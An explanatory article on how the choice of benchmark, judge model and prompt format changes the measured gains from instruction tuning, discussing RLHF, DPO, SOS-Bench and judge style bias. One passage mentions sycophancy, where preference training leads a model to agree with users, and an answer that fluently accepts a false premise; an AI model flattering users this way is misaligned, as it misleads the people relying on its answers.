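# How the Choice of Benchmark Changes the Measured Gains from Instruction Tuning

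## What instruction tuning changes and what a benchmark gain is

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a language model that continues text into one that answers requests. Developers usually report its success as a higher score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. To judge such a gain, a reader needs to know how the training changed the model and what the scoring rule measured.

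Every such model starts with pre-training, in which it processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and adjusts its internal weights to predict each next token. The result is called a base model. Because it was trained only to predict text, a base model treats a question as the start of a document and continues it. The most likely continuation may be an answer, but it may also be more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists.

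The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference between a base model and an instruction-tuned one with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida that year, an executive order about faith-based organisations, a deadline under an internet gambling law, and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI tuned from the same base model, stops after two sentences, one naming Bush and the other giving the dates of his two terms.

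Both outputs contain the right name, so a script that searches for "George W. Bush" would give both models full marks and show no gain from tuning. A person choosing the better answer would pick Tülu's almost every time. The measured gain on this one request can therefore be zero or close to the maximum, depending on the scoring method.

### What each stage of tuning changes

Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on pairs of requests and good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text. InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3, set the pattern. Its SFT set, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), was built from about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by hired contractors. SFT makes the model follow the question-and-answer format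 reliably, but the objective only rewards copying the demonstration and gives no information about which of two decent answers is better.

Preference optimisation supplies that information. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and had them rank the lot, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. They then trained a reward model, a second network that maps a prompt x and an answer y to a number r(x, y), by minimising the average over pairs of

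−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the other one and σ the logistic function. A reward difference of 1 therefore stands for a 73% predicted chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer. Finally they used reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later and simpler method, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly. In Lambert's account this stage works mostly on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller bump in capability.

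Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with a known answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement. Similar programs also score many mathematics and coding benchmarks, so the training signal and the test can be nearly the same.

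Does any of this give a model new abilities, or does it only bring out old ones? Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the two cases creation and elicitation, and their mathematics shows how large a gain elicitation alone can produce. If training maximises a reward R, with a penalty of weight β for leaving the base model's distribution p₀, the best attainable distribution is

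q(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

so training rescales the probabilities that the base model already had. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 1% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Let the right answer earn a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and let β be 0.1. The odds on the right answer go from 1:99 to e¹⁰:99, or about 222 to 1. A score of 1% becomes a score above 99%, and the tuned model produces nothing that the base model could not. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it explains why a jump in a score is weak evidence of a new ability. Better evidence comes from sampling the base model many times and looking for the right answer among the results.

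OpenAI took the elicitation view of its own work in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describing tuning as unlocking what GPT-3 could already do because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found something similar in open models after SFT in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. When they trained only a small set of added weights, tuning mainly changed how sentences began, and increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 52,000 or 326,000 brought no significant improvement. Retraining all the weights made the answers less factual.

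Lambert thinks the elicitation view holds for light tuning but not for frontier models, whose developers now use far more compute on reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It proposes that the effect depends on what the base model could already do, and that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations of existing skills. That seems right, and it means nobody can tell from the score alone whether training taught a given model new abilities or elicited ones it already had.

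### Three ways of scoring an answer

A ground-truth benchmark checks answers against a key, a program or a fixed rule. Lambert's sample item, in the style of the knowledge test MMLU, asks which of four theorems guarantees that a continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum and a minimum. The key is C, the Extreme Value Theorem. Even with a key, the tester can either use a script to search the model's written answer for the letter or compare the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D, which requires no written answer.

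Open-ended requests have no answer key. One substitute is a judge model, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Lambert shows how much formats vary with two answers to the question of how to sleep better. One is a single sentence of advice, and the other has headings, lists and a closing rule of thumb. If a judge model scored these answers, much of the score would depend on how it responds to the layout, because both contain sensible advice.

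The other substitute is a human vote. For InstructGPT, contractors compared answers to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent, such as one for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) collects votes from members of the public, who compare answers from two anonymous models. Votes and judge models often yield a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the voter or judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed opponent's.

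A leaderboard ranks models by their score on one benchmark, their average score over several, or a rating computed from votes. The ranks don't show how large the differences are, so models in adjacent places may be a tenth of a point apart or ten points apart.

### The apparent gain

The apparent gain is the tuned model's score minus the comparison model's score on a stated benchmark b under a stated evaluation protocol p:

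G(b, p) = S(tuned model; b, p) − S(comparison model; b, p)

The protocol is everything besides the questions that affects the score: the prompt format, any worked examples in the prompt, the sampling, how a script extracts the answer, and the scoring rule. The comparison model is often the base model, but it can be an earlier tuned version or a competitor's product. G depends on the benchmark b and the protocol p as well as the tuned model, so a claim like "tuning added twelve points" is incomplete unless it names the benchmark and protocol.

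The measured gain from instruction tuning depends partly on how the untuned model is prompted. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. A model compared with itself would win half the time, so the apparent gain is 35 points without the examples and 21 with them, a reduction of two-fifths.

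On other tests by Ouyang and colleagues, the size and even the sign of the difference change:

| Test | Protocol | InstructGPT against GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts in tasks such as summarising | Contractors check the output | Better: 21% against 41% |
| Toxic output | Prompt asks for respectful text | Better: about 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| Toxic output | No such request | About the same |
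| Toxic output | Prompt asks for toxic text | Much worse |
| Social bias (Winogender, CrowS-Pairs) | Probabilities of paired sentences | No improvement |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD, DROP) | Answer key | Worse |

Two benchmarks with the same stated purpose can also give opposite results. In *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026), an instruction-tuning adapter (a small set of extra weights) raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FollowBench from 4.0 to 4.5. The same adapter lowered its score from 13.9% to 11.9% on IFBench, where a program strictly checks whether the response meets the instructions. The two-point drop may be noise, but it is no sign of better instruction following. The adapters in these experiments brought large gains in numeric reasoning, which was not their purpose.

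The measured gain also depends on the starting model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports substantial gains for small models but mixed, often marginal gains for large ones, where the base model can score higher than the tuned one.

### What can raise the score

Eight things can push G up, often several at once, and a user of the model would notice only some of them.

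1. The model has more ability. It solves problems that it used to fail however people asked. Users with such problems notice.
2. The model uses an existing ability more reliably. Ouyang and colleagues asked about the purpose of a list in a short program. GPT-3 responded with four made-up multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT with an explanation (not quite a correct one). Yet GPT-3 does answer that question about half the time. Users notice this kind of gain at once, perhaps more than they notice new ability.
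3. The model complies with the answer format. One popular set of mathematics training data puts the final answer in a box and another puts it after a fixed phrase, and a script that looks for one can miss the other. Lambert warns that formatting can take a score from 60% to near zero. Someone reading the answers sees little difference, although someone whose software has to parse them sees a great deal.
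4. The model has practised the question type. The mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K come with training sets of similar problems. Practice helps users who ask that sort of question and may do nothing for the rest. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), a position paper, argues that modern tuning leans heavily in this direction.
5. The training data contained leaked test items. Users notice nothing.
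6. The answers appeal to the judge. According to Lambert, a few thousand SFT examples can lift results on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which use judge models, and on Arena, without always carrying over to harder tasks. Users notice the polish, and may well like it, but they need not get more correct answers.
7. The developer reported selectively, for instance by publishing six favourable benchmarks out of ten. The model is the same either way, so there is nothing to notice.
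8. Chance. Lambert cites the developers of the open model Olmo 3, who found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most of their evaluations with the set-up held constant. At 1.5 points per score, and with independent errors, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A two-point gain can then come from nothing at all, and users will see exactly that.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

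Developers often present the results of tuning as progress in alignment. In this literature, an "aligned" model is usually one that is helpful, honest and harmless. The three words come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which recommends them as simple and memorable but concedes that they are ambiguous. For Ouyang and colleagues, a helpful model helps users solve their task, an honest one does not fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless one does not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

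These aims can conflict, most plainly when a user asks for help with something harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that testers could provoke harmful output far more easily from models trained for helpfulness alone than from models trained for both.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are hard to measure, so researchers measure stand-ins. For helpfulness, Ouyang and colleagues used the preferences of contractors, who had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customer wanted. For honesty, they used truthfulness, because they could not compare a model's output with its beliefs. For harmlessness, they stopped asking contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much speculation about how the output would be used, and instead counted narrower things such as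 sexual or violent content.

A score can therefore rise while helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness stay the same. For example, a model that learns to end every answer with the phrase a scoring script looks for gains points, but it gives users the same information, falsehoods and dangerous advice as before. Leaked test items, selective reporting and lucky runs also raise scores without changing these qualities.

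The qualities that appeal to a judge can conflict with honesty. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote a fluent paragraph that attributed several theories to unnamed experts, then said that no hard evidence supports them. GPT-3 rambled about the taste of enlightenment. Most judges would probably prefer InstructGPT's answer, although it accepts a false premise. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes a related side effect of RLHF called sycophancy, in which training that rewards agreeable answers encourages a model to agree with its users.

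Someone checking a published gain should first ask whether the benchmark matches the claim, then whether both models were tested comparably, and then whether either model was trained on the question type or on leaked test items. If the scores come from a judge model or public votes, they should also check how much style affected the scores. Safety claims need a measurement separate from general capability. Finally, they should test whether the remaining difference exceeds chance and report it with its benchmark and protocol.

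## Choosing benchmarks that match the claim

Claims about tuned models tend to be broad ("more helpful", "better aligned", "stronger in Russian"), while any one benchmark covers a narrow range of behaviour. The safest approach is to start with the claim and then choose benchmarks that test it.

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names both models and the people who should benefit.
2. Name the property that must differ between the models if the claim is true, and state what it excludes. "Helpful" is too vague to test, but "obeys explicit instructions about length, format and content" is specific enough.
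3. List benchmarks on which the tuned model would probably fail to improve if the claim were false. A score that would rise anyway is no evidence.
4. Fix the list, the evaluation protocol and any weights before seeing a result.

| Claim about the tuned model | Test that could show it false | Test that fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| It obeys explicit instructions better | IFEval, where a program checks each instruction | A judge model's overall preference |
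| It makes fewer false statements | Fact-checks of its own answers | Multiple-choice knowledge questions |
| It is more useful to Russian speakers | Questions that Russian speakers wrote | English questions in translation |
| Its users prefer its answers | Blind votes by those users on their own requests | Accuracy on exam questions |

A preference score is the right measure for the claim in the last row, but not for the other three claims.

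### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and helpfulness is another such property.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The task may be a poor sample of the phenomenon, or the metric may be a poor measure of success at the task.

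A test has face validity if it looks like a test of the property, content validity if it covers all the important parts of the property, ecological validity if its tasks resemble real use, and predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. Anyone with a table of scores can also check convergent validity, which means that the scores agree with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity, which means that they don't simply follow tests of something else.

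Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers. The test has high face validity but omits part of what most people mean by mathematics.

Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". About 53% came with evidence of construct validity, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. People who use an existing benchmark will therefore often have to argue for its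 validity themselves.

The reviewers recommend that a benchmark measure only the phenomenon it targets, which matters especially for instruction tuning. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured output format such as JSON, and a tuned model can score higher on these just by following the format better. The reviewers suggest testing the format skill separately and allowing retries. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

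### SOS-Bench: four measures of the same training step

By 2024, many papers on preference optimisation claimed better instruction following, less harm or better reasoning based mainly on judge models' verdicts. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested whether those verdicts correlate with ground-truth scores. They combined 19 existing benchmarks, totalling 152,380 items, into SOS-Bench and sorted them into world knowledge (representing honesty), instruction following (helpfulness) and safety (harmlessness). For comparison, they used Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 500 difficult user questions with those of an early GPT-4.

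In their main experiment on preference optimisation, they took three versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained with SFT on a different dataset, and then applied DPO using about 60,000 more examples. All values below are percentages or percentage points.

| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) |
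| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) |
| 95% margin per score | ±0.5 | ±3.4 to ±3.6 | ±0.3 | not given |

The margin on a difference between two independent scores is about 1.4 times the margin on each, or roughly 0.7 points for knowledge, 5 for instruction following and 0.4 for safety. All three drops in knowledge scores exceed their margin. None of the changes in instruction following comes close to its margin, so the table does not show whether DPO made these models better at following instructions. The safety gain is large for Magpie and marginal for the other two.

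Feuer and colleagues propose calling one model better aligned than another only if it is statistically better on all three ground-truth measures. DPO met this standard in none of three cases, but succeeded in all three when the same models were judged by Arena-Hard.

They also tried other preference methods on the UltraChat model. IPO gave the highest Arena-Hard score (15.7%) and the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. ORPO was best on those two and cut safety from 47.9 to 43.1. A developer choosing between IPO and ORPO would thus be choosing a benchmark, whether or not they noticed. (The UltraChat figures need some care. The comparison of methods lists the DPO model's safety as 46.8 and the SFT model's win rate as 4.4%. With those values, safety falls by 1.1 points and the win rate rises by 9.4.)

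The names of the three measures don't fully describe their contents. The published margins of error match what one would get by pooling all the items and counting each once. In such a pool, 45% of the safety items come from BBQ, a test of social bias, and another 24% from SaladBench. Instruction following has only 740 items, so its margins are wide. "World knowledge" includes coding, mathematics and reasoning problems.

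Using knowledge to stand for honesty is harder to defend. Feuer and colleagues are right that a model cannot tell the truth if it does not know it, but a model can also know the truth and say something else. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) reports that going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised a tuned model's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 44.8 to 49.3 but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, from 44.6 to 41.6. Larger models stated more correct facts but also hedged and refused more often. Losing a point or two on a knowledge test after DPO is a real drawback, but it does not show that the model became less honest.

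These results all come from models of about 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and from one preference dataset. Feuer and colleagues mention earlier work that found such losses only in small models, but they did not test larger ones.

### How well the benchmarks agreed

If Arena-Hard measured the same property as the ground-truth suites, it should rank models similarly. Feuer and colleagues checked this with eight leading models of the time.

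| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM (both ground-truth) | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena (both preference) | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The pattern is what one would expect if preference benchmarks and ground-truth suites measure different things. But with only eight models, the uncertainty is large. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, and the interval around 0.81 from about 0.2 to 1.0. The order of the six values is suggestive, but the individual values are too imprecise to rely on.

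### Did the judges reward style?

To find out what the judge models were rewarding, Feuer and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that the judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. Across four judge models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score. Completeness came next (0.96), then correctness (0.88), safety (0.73) and conciseness (0.11).

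In a second experiment, the researchers altered the answers of their top-scoring model, Magpie with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The model's score fell by 8% when the wording was repetitive, 13% when each answer contained one wrong fact, 63% when the answers were shortened, and 96% when they were sarcastic. The researchers concluded that LLM judges' scores depend more on style than on factuality and safety.

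That comparison is less fair than it looks. In the published sample, a user wants a chatbot that answers questions from CSV and PDF files. The "wrong" version changes one sentence, about making data formats consistent, in an answer of several hundred words. The sarcastic version rewrites the whole answer, following a prompt to be as rude as possible and annoy the reader. Many people would mind the sarcastic version more. The shortened version lost explanations as well as padding. A fair comparison of style with accuracy would need some answers that are as thoroughly wrong as the sarcastic ones are rude.

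The 0.999 correlation between style and the overall verdict has a different problem, which is that the same judge gave both in the same response. A judge who likes an answer overall may mark it up on every criterion (a halo effect), so style could correlate almost perfectly with the verdict without having caused it. Evidence in the paper's appendix suggests this happened. In 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style were about equally tied to a single common factor. The instructions also told judges to mark down long lists and generic introductions, yet the top-scoring model's sample answer opens with "What a fantastic idea!" and consists mostly of lists. The style scores probably reflected more than the style described in the instructions.

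In a follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found the halo on a larger scale, with correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria on Arena-Hard. Asking for each criterion separately changed the raw scores but not the order of the models, so the overlap isn't simply a result of requesting all the scores at once. Yet on average, the five criteria together left about 55% of the variation in individual verdicts unexplained. Once Arena-Hard's procedure had turned the verdicts into ratings, a simple weighted sum of the criteria explained nearly all the variation. Part of the near-perfect correlation from 2024 may therefore come from the aggregation.

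The judge experiments support only the conclusion that a win rate on Arena-Hard is poor evidence about correctness or safety in particular, because the judge does not separate them from its overall judgment of a response. The section on judge models covers the other experiments needed to test whether style drives that judgment, including ones that control for length.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested the effect of telling GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first when judging two fixed sets of answers. The total score moved by half a point, well within its margin of error. The verdict (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 27% of the questions, but it also changed on 21% when Yorke reran the original instructions. The two models may have been about equally accurate, in which case we would not expect the total to move. Still, the result means that telling a judge to value accuracy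 is not enough to turn a preference benchmark into an accuracy benchmark.

### Later results on the same question

Two later papers give conflicting evidence on the SOS-Bench finding. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) offers weak support. The DPO setting with the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had an average accuracy 1.5% below that of the paper's own method on a set of ground-truth tests. This is the same trade-off on a different judge benchmark, but the support is weak because the comparison favours the paper's own method.

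The other result comes from *LSC-DPO* (2026), which re-ran Arena-Hard on publicly released Llama-3-8B models trained on the same data as those in the UltraChat row above. GPT-4.1 was the judge because OpenAI had retired the original one. The SFT model scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%, and all eight preference methods scored below plain SFT. On AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, the methods had scored above SFT, and the paper does not explain the reversal.

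Feuer and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points, but the re-run showed a loss of about 10. If the new judge is the cause, then the finding that "judges reward preference optimisation" partly reflected one version of GPT-4. That would strengthen the broader warning, because a benchmark that shows a gain with one judge and a loss with another cannot be a stable measure of alignment.

### Averaging and weighting

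Developers often reduce a suite to its average, and the UltraChat row shows how much that average depends on what goes in. The mean change over the three ground-truth measures is

(−1.8 − 2.0 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ −1.1

and with Arena-Hard as a fourth measure of equal weight it is

(−1.8 − 2.0 + 0.6 + 4.6) / 4 ≈ +0.4.

The same training step lowers one average and raises the other. The effect changes sign once Arena-Hard's weight exceeds about 19%.

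Adding win rates to accuracies is questionable because they are on different scales. A win rate, unlike an accuracy, depends on the opponent, so a weaker opponent raises it even when the model's answers stay the same. Win rates also tend to vary more between models. Among the six models in the SOS-Bench table, the standard deviation is 12.8 points for Arena-Hard scores and 1.6 points for knowledge scores. If the raw scores are weighted equally, Arena-Hard largely determines the ranking.

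The usual remedy is to divide each gain by the standard deviation s of that benchmark's scores across a fixed set of reference models:

standardised gain = G(b, p) / s(b, p)

For UltraChat, with the six models as the reference set, this gives:

| Measure | Change in points | Standard deviation | Standardised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | −1.8 | 1.56 | −1.15 |
| Instruction following | −2.0 | 3.09 | −0.65 |
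| Safety | +0.6 | 2.54 | +0.24 |
| Arena-Hard | +4.6 | 12.80 | +0.36 |
| Mean | +0.4 | | −0.30 |

The average is negative again. Six models are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, so a real evaluation should use a larger set, chosen beforehand. Another reasonable conversion puts each score p on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)). It gives a mean change of about +0.07, because that scale stretches differences between scores near zero, where the win rates were. Since reasonable methods can give averages with opposite signs, a report should give every score separately. If it also needs an average, it should state the weights and the reason for them.

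### Which training data wins depends on the test

The choice of benchmark also affects which instruction-tuning dataset looks best. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on twelve datasets, one at a time, and tested each resulting model on knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, multilingual reading, coding and open-ended requests. Of the twelve, Flan V2 was best for knowledge, SuperNI for multilingual reading, GPT4-Alpaca for coding, ShareGPT for open-ended requests, and CoT, a set of worked solutions, for mathematics and reasoning. Combining datasets gave the best average, but the combined sets came first on only two of the six tests.

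"How Far Can Camels Go?" compares models tuned on different instruction datasets by averaging five ground-truth scores with a win rate from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The model tuned on ShareGPT has a higher average than the one tuned on CoT, 42.0 to 33.9. Without AlpacaEval, the CoT model scores higher, 39.5 to 36.3. The models tuned on GPT4-Alpaca and Open Assistant rank second and third among the single-dataset models on the six-test average, but on the five remaining tests they average 32.5 and 32.6, slightly below the untuned model's 33.6.

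When scores are standardised against the twelve models, ShareGPT still leads across six tests (0.73 against 0.52) and CoT still leads across five (0.78 against 0.51). Standardising stops one benchmark from dominating through its scale, but someone must still decide whether the claim should include open-ended preference.

Human ratings in the same study give another reason to keep the scores separate. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mix that included GPT outputs had an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.6%, compared with 43.4% for a 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data. But when people judged each answer by itself, they found more of the larger model's answers acceptable.

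Specialised data can also look good or bad depending on the test. Training on CoT data raised LLaMA 13B's score on GSM8K from 14.5% to 40.0%. In SOS-Bench, a Llama 3 model trained on 400,000 mathematics examples from MetaMath scored 3.3% on mathematics, against 13.8% for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 Instruct. These findings don't conflict, because the SOS-Bench problems are harder and the training differed in many other ways. But a claim that data improves mathematics is of little use unless it specifies the kind of mathematics.

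### Translated and native tests

A test's language of origin can have the same effect. Developers who want a model to work in Spanish or Chinese can train it on examples that native speakers wrote or, more cheaply, on translations from English. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared the two for Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They tuned eight base models on equal amounts of native and machine-translated data, then tested them on benchmarks of both origins. Three results (in percent) give the picture:

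| Test | Origin | Model | Native data | Translated data (two translators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, Chinese exam questions | Native | Qwen1.5-4B | 65.3 | 59.3, 59.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | Translated | Gemma-7B | 32.5 | 33.6, 36.8 |
| XQuAD, answers from a passage | Translated | Llama 2 7B | 30.3 | 20.8, 21.1 |

Models trained on native data usually scored higher than those trained on translated data on the native tests, but had no consistent advantage on MGSM and a translated MMLU. A developer who used only those two benchmarks would conclude that translated data is good enough, and could decide not to pay native writers because of tests that have little power to detect the difference.

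A benchmark's origin only partly explains the gap, because XQuAD was translated from English by humans and still produced a large one. XQuAD requires the model to write an answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that some differences in tuning data appear in such tests but not in structured ones. The gap also depended on the learning rate. With a rate a hundred times lower, the gap on XQuAD shrank to under one point for all four of the larger models they list, although for Llama 2 7B this was because the native-data score fell to 18.5.

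To separate bad translation from missing local knowledge, they translated native Chinese training examples into English and back. Models trained on this text beat those trained on translated English examples in every comparison on CMMLU, even though the text had been translated twice. The English examples fell short mainly because they lacked content about China. The equivalent test in Russian gave mixed results. Knowledge of China is part of being useful to Chinese speakers, so a suite made only of translated questions has poor content validity for a claim about that usefulness.

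### Fixing the suite in advance

With so many defensible tests and averages, a developer who chooses among them after seeing the results can nearly always find a gain. Suppose tuning has no effect and the scores on ten independent benchmarks are each equally likely to rise or fall. At least three will rise about 95% of the time. If each difference has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the earlier figure for run-to-run noise, the best of the ten will show a gain of about 3.2 points on average.

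A written plan removes most of this freedom. It should contain:

- the claim, the property and the result that would count against it;
- the benchmarks, with their versions, and which one is primary;
- the comparison model and the full evaluation protocol, including the exact version of any judge model;
- the weights and the reference models, if there will be an average;
- the questions reserved for the final test, which nobody should use while developing the model.

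For judge benchmarks, Yorke recommends adding a few alternative judge set-ups, also chosen in advance, and running each twice. The tester can then see how much the gain depends on the wording of the judge's instructions.

*LSC-DPO* leaves Arena-Hard out of its main results because the original judge no longer exists, and puts the unfavourable re-run in an appendix. That reason is fair and openly stated, but the authors settled on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench after seeing that Arena-Hard reversed the usual pattern. With a dated plan that named a replacement judge, readers wouldn't have to wonder whether the missing judge or the unfavourable result came first. Without such a plan, publishing the unfavourable result, as the authors did, was the next best option.

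## Giving the base and the tuned model a comparable test

After choosing the benchmarks, a tester still has to decide how to prompt each model. Using the same prompt for both often handicaps one of them, because a tuned model does best with requests formatted as they were in its training, and a base model has had no such training. A comparable test gives each model a good chance to perform well, which sometimes requires two different prompts.

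The prompt can matter more than the tuning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, put the 500 competition problems of the MATH-500 benchmark to two base models that Alibaba had pre-trained for mathematics. Only the prompt changed (scores in percent):

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a dialogue with an assistant that reasons inside tags | 21.2 | 0.0 |
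| Qwen's own chat format | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| The question alone | 61.8 | 69.0 |

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 82.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the 7B model. Subtracting each of the four base scores in turn gives a gain of 82.9, 32.3, 21.3 or 13.9 points. The base and tuned scores come from two laboratories' set-ups, so the exact gains mean little. But a developer could make the gain from tuning look much larger by testing the base model with the first prompt.

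### Chat templates

Developers usually train a tuned model on conversations wrapped in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where each speaker's turn starts and ends. Most base models were trained on little text in that form. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official template substantially lowered the scores of two Qwen2.5 base models.

Some base models do better with a template, though. Liu and colleagues found that the dialogue prompt that reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B to zero made Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer a question rather than just continue it. They suspect that Alibaba's pre-training text already contained questions joined to their answers. If so, Qwen's "base" models had a form of instruction tuning before their official tuning, and gains measured from them will look small for that reason too.

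The evidence is mixed on whether tuned models score higher with their own chat template. Hochlehnert and colleagues got the best results with a mathematics prompt inside the template, and scores fell when they removed the template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that adding the template lowered accuracy for each of six models on a sample of 200 mathematics questions. Its prompts each included one worked example, while those of Hochlehnert and colleagues had none, which may explain the difference. Either way, a tester has to try prompts with and without the template on both the base and the tuned model.

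### Worked examples and written reasoning

A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction, and a few-shot prompt adds some worked examples. Examples tend to help a base model because they make an answer the natural continuation of the prompt and show what the answer should look like. Leaving them out can therefore exaggerate the gain from tuning, as it did for InstructGPT.

The content of the examples matters as well. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, which usually raises mathematics scores. Many models now do this unprompted. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 43% of the replies still ran past 16 tokens, and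 the share for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. A judge model found a reasoning step in 63% of the long replies it read.

A test that asks for only the answer may compare a tuned model that reasons with a base model that guesses. Ariel and colleagues prevented this by writing the start of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the reply off at most 16 tokens later. They tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought raised its score by 2.7 points over its ordinary direct answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. In the ordinary direct-answer test, the model had written long replies to 79% of the questions. If those replies already had the full benefit of reasoning, the gain over ordinary answers should be about 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

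Examples had a similar effect. Five examples that showed only final answers lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by 5.7 points when the models could write freely and raised it by 2.9 points when they could not. The models largely copied the examples' style, and the share of long replies fell from 44% to 4%.

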